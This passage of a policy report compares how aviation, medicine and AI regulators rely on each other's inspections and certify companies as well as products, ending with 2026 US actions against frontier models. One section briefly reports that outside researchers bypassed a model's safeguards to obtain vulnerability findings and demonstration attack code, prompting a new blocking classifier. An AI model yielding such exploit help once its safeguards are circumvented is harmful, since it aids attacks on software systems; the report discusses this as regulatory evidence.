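Regulators could probably remove more duplication in countries such as India and China, where FDA inspectors have sometimes encountered another regulator at the same plant. EMA says that since October 2025, European authorities can choose, case by case, to use FDA inspections of plants outside the United States and postpone their own. The effect will depend on how often they do so.

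### Do inspectors find the same faults?

A regulator can sensibly rely on foreign inspectors only if they notice roughly what its own inspectors would. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines regulators, tries to ensure this by developing common GMP standards, training inspectors, and assessing each authority before letting it join. By 2018 it had 52 members, including the FDA. Members can share inspection reports, but they are not required to share them or act on them. *Quality of medicines* reports that Australia's regulator uses other members' inspections to clear foreign plants and has greatly reduced its own visits abroad.

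That study, by two officials of Brazil's regulator and a university colleague, also compared Brazil's inspections of foreign plants with other regulators' published results. Brazil had not yet joined PIC/S.

| Regulator | Inspections | Share with the worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2015 and 2016 | 255, all abroad | 12.5% |
| United States, fiscal year 2016 | 1,429, at home and abroad | 2.8% |
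| European Union, 2016 | 2,293, at home and abroad | About 1% |
| Canada, fiscal year 2014–15 | 442, all at home | About 3% |

The regulators found similar kinds of fault. Brazil's inspectors most often found problems with documents and buildings, and so did PIC/S members in a 2011 survey. The FDA's most common complaint in 2016 was that a plant had not written down its procedures or had not fully followed them.

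The large difference in failure rates may arise partly because regulators set different thresholds for failing a plant. Brazil fails a plant for one critical fault or six major ones. Nineteen of its inspections found a critical fault, so the other 13 failures must have come from major faults, which another regulator might have told the plant to correct without failing it. But those 19 are 7.5 percent of Brazil's inspections, still well above the American and European failure rates. Brazil may count more faults as critical, or the plants may have followed different practices for products they sold there. Brazil was also inspecting many plants for the first time, and it failed 20 of those 101 plants but only 12 of the 154 it had visited before.

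Failure rates can also change a lot within one agency. In this comparison, 2.8 percent of FDA inspections ended in the worst result, compared with 18 percent in fiscal year 2025, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of inspection. A gap between two countries' regulators is therefore weak evidence that one of them is missing problems.

The similar patterns of faults are only mildly reassuring, because poor paperwork is common and any two groups of inspectors would probably find plenty of it. To learn whether inspectors notice the same faults, regulators would have to send separate teams to the same plants at about the same time, without letting either team see the other's notes. The FDA's pre-recognition reviews of European inspectors came closer to such a test than Brazil's comparison did, because observers could see what the inspectors looked at and what they missed.

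### Certificates that cross borders

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which nearly every country has joined, requires governments to accept each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the issuing country's requirements meet international minimum standards. A Japanese airliner can therefore land in Los Angeles without first passing an FAA inspection.

This duty does not extend to foreign-designed aircraft that someone wants to register locally. If an American company buys a Canadian jet for its US fleet, the FAA has to issue its own type certificate for the design. It normally does this by *validation*, reviewing the Canadian approval instead of starting from nothing. Lampert and Shepardson explain in *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat* (2026) that the country where a company designs an aircraft vouches for its safety. Other countries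 typically validate that decision, but they can refuse or ask for more data.

Countries that trade many aircraft sign bilateral agreements, and their regulators then write technical procedures that determine how much each will recheck the other's findings. The United States has had such an agreement with Canada since 2000 and with the EU since 2011. Under the US-EU procedures, each regulator accepts many of the other's routine approvals with little or no technical review. When one has certified a new airliner, the other reviews mainly its novel features and areas where their rules differ.

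The importing country normally reviews the factory even less, relying on the exporting country to supervise production and to certify that each aircraft matches the approved design. The US–EU agreement also lets each side approve repair stations in the other's territory based largely on local inspections. As with medicines, regulators share their checks of the organization more easily than their decisions about the product.

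### Auditing the regulators

A foreign airline that flies to the United States holds an air operator certificate from its home country. The FAA can't supervise the airline's training and maintenance as closely as it does an American airline's, so it checks whether the home regulator does. Under a program that began in 1992, FAA staff assess whether a country's laws, inspectors and procedures meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. If they don't, the country's airlines can keep their existing routes to the United States but can't add new ones.

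The FAA downgraded Mexico's rating in 2021 and restored it in 2023. For more than two years, even well-run Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States. This restriction is crude, but it gives airlines a reason to press their government for a better regulator, which the FAA couldn't otherwise demand.

ICAO has regularly audited national regulators since 1999, covering subjects such as licensing, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation. These audits show whether a regulator has the laws, people and procedures it needs, but they are less useful for predicting whether it will make a bad decision about a particular aircraft. The FAA, for example, was among the most respected regulators in the world when it approved the 737 MAX.

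### After the 737 MAX

Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, whose governments had relied on the FAA's approval of the design. Canadian authorities had also essentially rubber-stamped the aircraft, according to John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University (The Canadian Press, *Fact File*, 2026). The FAA's mistake about MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, had therefore spread to every country that relied on its judgment.

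After the crashes, the main foreign regulators would no longer let the MAX fly just because the FAA said it was safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency assigned around 20 experts to it for about 20 months (EASA, 2020) and ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. Its executive director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency had become less and less involved in reviewing FAA-approved designs since the 2011 agreement. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that he promised a more independent approach. Transport Canada also ran its own tests and says its experts were "instrumental" in guiding the design changes (Transport Canada, 2021).

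The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, and Canada and the EU followed in January 2021. They accepted the same redesign but disagreed about the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn pilots that the wing is about to lose lift. A failed sensor can keep it shaking falsely and distract the crew. Canada required a procedure that let pilots switch it off by pulling a circuit breaker, with coloured caps to mark the right one. EASA agreed, but the FAA and Brazil's regulator did not. Aviation Week's *Transport Canada To Unground Boeing 737 MAX On Jan. 20* reports that the FAA's operations staff liked the idea, but its certification staff worried that pilots would pull the wrong breaker or stop watching their instruments. Canada also required extra pilot training.

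The disagreement shows that the foreign reviewers were doing more than checking the FAA's paperwork, though it doesn't show which side was right. They still relied on Boeing for much of the data, so their reviews were only partly independent. A drawback of the extra scrutiny was that the MAX stayed grounded in Europe for about ten weeks after the FAA had cleared it.

### The 2026 dispute over business jets

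Canada's more cautious approach later became part of a trade dispute. Gulfstream, an American manufacturer, makes business jets that compete with those of Canada's Bombardier. The FAA approved Gulfstream's G500 in 2018, its G600 in 2019, its G700 in 2024 and its G800 in 2025. Canada had approved none of them by the start of 2026. Gulfstream told AIN (2026) that its Canadian applications for the G500 and G600 had been pending for about six years, and that those for the G700 and G800 dated from 2024.

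Gradek said that Canada was worried about fuel freezing in very cold conditions. The FAA had approved the G700 and G800 conditionally, giving Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that their fuel systems work properly where ice may form, according to Newsday (2026). That condition doesn't explain the long delay for the G500 and G600, but Canada's eventual certificate for those two models includes extra requirements on the fuel system, operation after long exposure to cold, and stall warning, as Niles reports in *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’*. These requirements are consistent with Gradek's account, but they don't prove that safety concerns caused the whole delay, which Gradek also blamed on staff shortages and the closer reviews that followed the MAX crashes.

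On January 29, 2026, President Trump announced that the United States was "decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50 percent tariff. As ch-aviation pointed out, the president had no direct legal authority to decertify aircraft, and a White House official told The Canadian Press (2026) that only new aircraft would be affected. American and Delta use Canadian-made aircraft on many regional routes. Airline officials warned that if the United States decertified aircraft for economic reasons, other countries could do the same, according to *Trump says US decertifying Bombardier Global Express until Canada certifies Gulfstream* (2026).

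The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said he expected other countries to accept his agency's certifications. In Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump’s Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026), he questioned whether they were putting as much effort into reviewing American aircraft as the FAA put into theirs. He had some reason to complain, since the FAA had approved Bombardier's Global 8000 in December 2025, the month after Canada did. However, that jet was easier to review because it was developed from an earlier model.

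Canada approved the G500 and G600 on February 15, 17 days after the threat, and the G700 and G800 on February 23. The transport minister rejected suggestions that political pressure had influenced the decision. Transport Canada had been working on the older models before the threat. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* (2026) notes that the regulator settled a special condition for their electrical systems on December 10, 2025. But Gulfstream had waited six years for those two approvals, and the threat very likely sped them up. Canada also approved the newer jets about ten months before the FAA's deadline for the fuel tests.

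In September, after trade talks collapsed, Trump said that Bombardier could no longer sell jets in the United States unless it built them there. He wrote: "Their products aren't good enough!", according to Reuters' *Trump says Canada’s Bombardier cannot sell in US unless it builds* (2026). He dropped the threat in October after Kansas politicians objected, and his government took no action against the company. Reuters' *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026) reports that the reason he gave was Bombardier's jobs in Kansas. He did not cite anything the FAA had learned about the jets.

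Nobody carried out the threats, but they may still have damaged regulators' trust in each other's findings. A foreign regulator that reads Canada's approval of the G700 now has to wonder whether Canada approved it because its engineers were satisfied or because its government wanted to avoid a tariff. If Canada had instead been delaying approval to protect Bombardier, as Trump claimed, its approvals would be no more trustworthy.

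### When reliance is worth the risk

The clearest benefit of reliance is that regulators don't have to inspect sites that another competent regulator already inspects. But a plant that used to receive both American and European inspectors may now receive only one team. If inspectors become less effective at plants they know well, as the study of medical device recalls suggests, losing a foreign team that is less familiar with the plant could do more harm than the drop in visits alone would, especially where the local inspectors rarely change.

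A mistaken design approval can do more damage than a mistaken plant inspection because it affects every copy of the aircraft, wherever it flies. Regulators therefore have good reason to keep some review of their own for new designs while sharing factory inspections more freely. They can reduce the work by concentrating on novel features, but a foreign reviewer who did this might well have missed MCAS, because Boeing and its delegated staff had avoided presenting the software as a new function.

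The US–EU medicines agreement had several advantages and succeeded where the 1998 version had failed. Both sides applied broadly similar manufacturing rules and had spent years cooperating on inspections, and in 2012 Congress had given the FDA explicit power to rely on foreign inspections. The FDA could examine each European authority's actual work and accept only part of it, as it did with Malta's. It also kept the right to read inspection reports, send its own inspectors and suspend recognition. Even so, recognition of every EU country's authority for human medicines came more than 20 years after the first agreement.

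A regulator also needs enough expertise of its own to notice when its trust is misplaced. EASA could assign 20 experts to the MAX partly because it certifies Airbus's airliners and so employs people who know how to examine them. Many smaller countries have no aircraft industry and no such staff. When the FAA's approval of the MAX turned out to be wrong, they could ground the aircraft but had to wait for a larger regulator to decide when it was safe.

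## Attempts to certify software makers as well as software

Aviation and medicines regulators inspect factories largely because a factory can turn a good design into a bad product. Software makers hardly face this problem, since every copy of a program is identical to the original, but they change the design far more often. FDA estimated in its *Software Precertification Program* (2019) that developers modify medical software every few weeks to months, while makers of physical devices modify theirs every few months to years. If a regulator approves a program in January, patients could be using the sixth version by December. The main reason to examine a software company is therefore to find out whether it can change its product safely after approval.

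The FDA and the European Union have both tried to certify makers of medical software as well as the software itself, some of which uses AI. These attempts are the nearest practical tests of paired licensing for AI models, though a frontier model can do thousands of jobs rather than a single one such as reading X-rays.

### The Precertification pilot

In July 2017 the FDA launched a pilot program called Software Precertification (Pre-Cert). The agency planned to appraise a company first and, if it did well, ask for less evidence about each of its products and let it sell some of them without review. The pilot covered programs that serve a medical purpose on their own, such as an app that diagnoses a skin condition, but not the software inside a pacemaker. An FDA official, O'Leary, later said the aim was to replace an "episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous", according to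 RAPS.

More than 100 companies showed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They agreed to let FDA staff visit and to share the measures they used to develop, test and maintain their software. The agency stopped at nine because it would have needed approval from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more. It picked companies partly for their record of quality, which was reasonable for designing an appraisal but meant the pilot could not show whether an appraisal would catch a bad company.

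The FDA planned to judge companies on five "excellence principles": product quality, patient safety, responsible clinical evaluation, cybersecurity, and a "proactive culture" of watching for problems and learning from them. It listed 12 areas to examine, including leadership, control of changes and supervision of contractors. None of the principles covered a company's finances, which the Department of Transportation checks for airlines. Finances matter because patients who depend on an app need somebody to maintain it. Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the pilot ended.

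Each company would choose its own performance measures and report them to the FDA, perhaps every quarter. It might count how many old bugs came back after updates, as a sign of how well it controlled changes. It could also decide which of its business units the FDA would appraise. This flexibility suited an industry whose developers work in very different ways, but it made companies hard to compare.

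A company that met all five principles but had a limited track record would get Level 1 precertification and could sell certain lower-risk software without review. One with a proven record would get Level 2 and could also sell some moderate-risk software without review. Other products would go through a shorter "streamlined review". A merger, a major reorganization or recurring safety problems could lead to a new appraisal.

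A product's risk category depended on how serious the illness was and what the software did about it. *Assessing the Food and Drug Administration's Risk-Based Framework for Software Precertification* (Alon, Stern and Torous, 2020) gives the example of a meditation app that claims to relieve anxiety. The app counts as treatment for a non-serious condition, which puts it in the second-lowest of four risk categories. A Level 1 company would need a streamlined review before selling it, but a Level 2 company would not.

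### Appraisals and mock reviews

The FDA never precertified a company, and during the testing it authorized no products through the pilot, according to FDA's *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*. It ran trial appraisals of companies instead. According to the FDA's mid-year update, each appraisal in 2019 took three or four days, and the team included at least one expert each in software, clinical matters, product review, compliance and business operations. The team met the people who worked on selected products and asked for evidence that their processes worked. The agency wanted these visits to be more collaborative than an audit and helped companies prepare for them. Companies may speak more openly during such visits, but the visits would be a poor way to discover falsified records like Ranbaxy's.

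FDA staff then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review. They selected software applications that the agency had already reviewed, took a smaller set of documents from each, and added an appraisal summary. Experienced reviewers generally reported that they could make a decision from this package. However, staff had written the summary from their visits to the pilot companies and public comments, not from a real appraisal of the product's maker. The reviewers' decisions could also have been wrong, and the agency's progress reports give neither the number of applications nor how often the mock decisions matched the original ones.

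Later the FDA put applications through both the ordinary review and a mock streamlined one. It reported in *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) that what reviewers needed from the withheld documents to reach a comparable outcome varied. They still needed the documents that connected the clinical evidence with the product's intended use. The FDA also found that companies had plenty of measures of usability and of how quickly they dealt with safety risks, but it had more trouble finding measures of whether the software improved health.

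In its 2019 update, the FDA wrote that it had "confirmed" that appraisals could give a comprehensive view of a company's capabilities. But that September, Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, told other regulators that the agency needed more appraisals to reach firm conclusions (Shuren, 2019, *U.S. FDA Update*).

### Why the FDA stopped

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it could not practically run such a program under its existing powers. Its report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), gives several reasons. The agency had planned to use its *De Novo* pathway, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, but few of the nine companies' products were suitable. A De Novo decision also sets rules for later devices of the same type from any maker, so the FDA could not limit the pilot's effects to volunteers. The agency also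 could not require the companies to supply extra information. They volunteered a good deal, but staff struggled to put it into a consistent form.

The pilot's design caused some of the trouble. FDA staff did not set criteria before the first appraisals because they wanted to see what companies actually did, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. They eventually collected 250 possible measures and sorted them into nine groups, such as complaints, defects and security. They learned more from data on whether a company's processes worked than from its written procedures.

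They also learned that product reviewers could use either a bare statement that a company was precertified or a detailed report that they could examine for themselves. A short summary was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. A regulator that has one team assess the company and another assess the product therefore has to decide whether the product team should accept the first team's verdict or examine its evidence.

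The FDA thought that appraising a company could save reviewers from examining the same development methods again for every product the company makes, but found that an appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. This is the most important finding for paired licensing. The agency was also not ready to say for which low-risk devices an appraisal alone would be enough. It still favoured a new system that combined company appraisals with narrower product reviews, and said that this would need legislation.

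The pilot tested feasibility, but it did not test the FDA's premise that rigorous development processes lead to safe and effective software. To test that, the agency would have had to appraise many companies, good and bad, against fixed criteria and then count the defects and injuries that followed. The study of device recalls by Ball and colleagues, which found fewer recalls at plants with better inspection results, is closer to such a test than anything in the pilot.

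### Critics of the pilot

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA in October 2018 and wrote again a year later with 18 detailed questions. They doubted that appraisals could protect the public, that the De Novo pathway was a proper legal basis for the pilot, and that data collected after release would be an effective safeguard. They also asked why companies with little or no experience of medical devices could take part, and why the FDA would keep the performance measures confidential.

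In its reply to the first letter, the agency had said that the program was critical for overseeing a rapidly changing field and that the De Novo pathway gave it enough authority for a pilot. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that a full program "would require new legislation to implement". Brad Thompson, a lawyer who represents device companies, said that he shared many of the senators' concerns and that the FDA had sidestepped the question about inexperienced companies. The senators were largely right about the law, since the agency's limited powers were a major reason the pilot failed.

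Lawyers also wondered what the appraisal added. FDA Law Blog's *Updates to FDA's Software Pre-Certification Program* points out that the excellence principles closely resembled the quality rules that device makers already had to follow, and that the FDA had not explained the connection. The agency said it would accept compliance with existing standards as evidence and wanted to go further on cybersecurity and clinical responsibility, but it never measured the benefit of the extra scrutiny. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* (2023) objects that the pilot was weighted toward large corporations, even though smaller companies produce many of the innovations.

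Alon and her colleagues tested the pilot's risk categories on 120 popular health apps. They put 58 in the lowest category, which would need no review, and 62 in categories that could need one, depending on the company's level. They could not find a standard measure that separated the two groups. They were worried about privacy because the exempt apps were more likely to collect health information (41 percent did, compared with 15 percent of the others). The categories were meant to sort apps by medical risk, so this is only a mild criticism of them. A step counter can collect a lot of personal data without giving anyone bad medical advice. But the finding shows that a regulator who exempts products based on one kind of risk may exempt some that pose another.

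### Change control plans

One part of the idea survived in how the FDA regulates changes to AI-based medical software. In 2019, while the pilot was running, the agency published a discussion paper that applied the same approach to these changes. It now lets a company submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application, describing the changes the company expects to make later and how it will test them. In February 2020 the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, an AI program that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with such a plan. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve these plans.

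The FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices, reissued in August 2025, asks a company to list the specific changes it plans to make and to set out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update. It also asks the company to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. FDA staff review this plan along with the product. The company can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

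Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults, and that the FDA has authorized it for two models of X-ray machine. In its plan, the company says it will add other models. For each one, it will retrain the software and test it on 1,000 images that it did not use in training. The updated software must find at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of the other images, on the old machines as well as the new one. (These figures are invented.)

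After the company retrains the software for a third machine, the software finds 94 percent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 8 percent of the other images. The company can release this update and tell hospitals what has changed. If the software had found only 90 percent, the company could not have released it under the plan or lowered the pass mark on its own.

If the engineers then notice that the software can also detect early lung cancer, the company needs a new authorization before selling it for that purpose, however accurate it is, because the FDA has never reviewed that medical use.

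A change control plan settles specific changes to one product in advance, whereas the rules on drug manufacturing sort changes into broad categories of potential harm. The plan also includes a pass mark that the regulator has agreed to beforehand, which the Pre-Cert appraisals lacked. But the company runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed, so the FDA depends on the company's honesty and competence each time. The agency can inspect the company's records later, but by then a faulty update may have reached every hospital that uses the product. The company must also know in advance what it will want to change and how to measure success, which is much easier for software that detects collapsed lungs than for a product with many uses.

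### Joint assessment under European device law

The European Union already requires an examination of both the company and the product for higher-risk medical devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer applies to a *notified body*, an organization (often a private company) that a national authority has designated to assess devices. In the Annex IX procedure, the notified body audits the manufacturer's *quality management system*, meaning its procedures for design, risk management, suppliers and monitoring after sale. It also examines the *technical documentation*, a file on the product that includes its design, test results and clinical evidence. The manufacturer must pass both parts before it can sell the device.

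The notified body examines products more closely when the risk is higher. It examines the file for every device in the highest class and for many implants in the class below. For most other devices in the middle classes, it examines a sample of files and relies on the manufacturer's quality system for the rest. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into at least the lower of the middle classes, so it generally needs a notified body's assessment.

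The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system. If the notified body has certified a particular device's file, it must also approve changes that could affect that device's safety or performance. A manufacturer that updates its software every month must therefore keep judging which updates are big enough to report.

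Europe has used joint assessment for decades, and its best-known failure came under an earlier version of the law. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone specified in its design file. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system, examined the design file and inspected the company eight times in about ten years without discovering the switch. French officials discovered it in 2010. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits or examine the devices. The current regulation requires unannounced audits partly because of this scandal.

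The case shows that one body can assess both the company and the product's file and still miss what happens in the factory. Manufacturers also choose and pay their notified body, which gives it some reason to avoid being stricter than its competitors.

### The route in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act borrows this procedure for some AI systems. Article 17 requires the provider of a *high-risk* system, a category that depends mainly on what the system is for, to have a quality management system. The provider must have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting, and make particular managers and staff responsible for them. Under the Annex VII procedure, a notified body assesses the quality management system and each AI system's technical documentation, then audits the provider periodically.

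The notified body has considerable powers on paper. It can examine the data that the provider used to train and test the system, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. If other checks are not enough, it can also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.

Few providers will have to go through this, however.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
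|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | A notified body, or the provider itself if it fully applies the EU's technical standards | December 2, 2027 |
| Most other listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider itself | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product, which adds the AI Act's requirements to its usual procedure | August 2, 2028 |

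Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if the relevant standards don't exist or if it has applied only some of them. In some cases, including systems for the police, a public authority takes the notified body's place. Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties under the Act, and Annex VII does not apply to those models.

A provider needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies its system. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and they appear in the technical documentation from the first assessment, even if the system keeps learning after release. This exemption is similar to the FDA's change control plans, and the two regulators may both find it hard to decide how specific a plan has to be.

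The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards were late. The Annex VII procedure therefore has little or no record so far. When one develops, it will mostly concern biometric systems, whose error rates a notified body can measure fairly directly, so it may provide little evidence of how well such a body could judge a system with no single purpose.

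## What current AI rules ask of the model and of the developer

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made rules for frontier models, but none requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing one. Developers must instead plan for serious risks, publish the plan and report what goes wrong. The US federal government went further in June 2026, when it forced two models off the market and delayed a third without a licensing law or published standards.

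### State laws and the EU code

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks and how it protects its models' weights from theft. One framework covers all the company's frontier models, so it resembles a factory's quality manual more than an application to approve a single drug.

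When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a report on that model, with a summary of its risk assessments. It must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies the same revenue threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers. As with drug plants, registration does not mean approval.

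The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that early versions of the other two states' laws, RAISE and SB 53, also required outside checks, but legislators removed them before the bills became law. If auditors in Illinois check a company mainly against its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

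The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a company-wide framework and a separate report on each model. It must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so.

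| Rules | Duties for each model | Duties for the developer | Who checks, and when | Can anyone refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Assess its risks and publish a report by the time of release | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | The emergency services office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue after a violation | No |
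| New York RAISE Act | Assess and reduce its risks | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents | A state office oversees developers, and the attorney general can sue after a violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assess and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework, undergo audits | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluate it and send a report to the EU's AI Office, normally before release | Maintain a safety framework, assign responsibility for risks, report incidents | The AI Office can examine a model or request documents at any time | No, but the European Commission can order a model's withdrawal |

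Under the EU code, the developer decides whether a model can go ahead, as the FAA does for an airliner and the FDA does for a drug. The developer promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends its report to the AI Office but does not have to wait for an answer, and in some cases it may send the full report up to 15 business days late.

American state officials can act only after a violation, and the penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model.

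CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. California's governor vetoed one of the demanding bills, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills includes this requirement. Building on existing practice makes the rules easier to follow, but a company that already had a good framework may not have to change much.

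### Two models withdrawn

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave access only to selected organizations. The White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release.

On June 2 President Trump settled for a voluntary program. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) orders agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered". Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. It concerns only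 the product and provides for no review of the developer's management, staff or procedures.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group for defensive work. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either version, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

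Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. According to DW, US officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit such abilities.

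Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the action before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied it was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said that this kind of letter did not require such a review.

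Anthropic thinks the government overreacted. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same attack code. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has not published an analysis that would let outsiders judge who is right.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that Amazon had found. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming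 requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests.

The episode gives some support for a power to act after release. Anthropic, the US and UK governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, yet the government learned of a new bypass within three days of the launch. The discovery came from outside the official checks, as did the customer complaint that exposed the contamination in valsartan. Whether this bypass was serious enough to justify a withdrawal is a separate question.

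Export control was also clumsy. The government restricted access by nationality, but Americans and allied governments lost access too. Many of those allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

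### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 shortly before its planned release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began the release with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected restrictions as severe as a limit of about 20 partners, each approved by the government.

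Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". On July 8 the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

Critics on both the right and the left say that this amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, agrees and argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler gave the critics some support when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the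 models".

The critics are right that OpenAI needed the government's consent in practice, though the restrictions on GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI bore the main burden of a licence, having to wait for permission, but had few of the protections that make licensing predictable. The FAA and the FDA apply published rules, whereas OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline for the government's answer and no formal way to appeal.

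Without published standards, it is also hard to rule out political motives. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but says the administration's history of punishing opponents leaves little reason to trust it. Political motives were similarly hard to rule out in the threats against Canadian jets.

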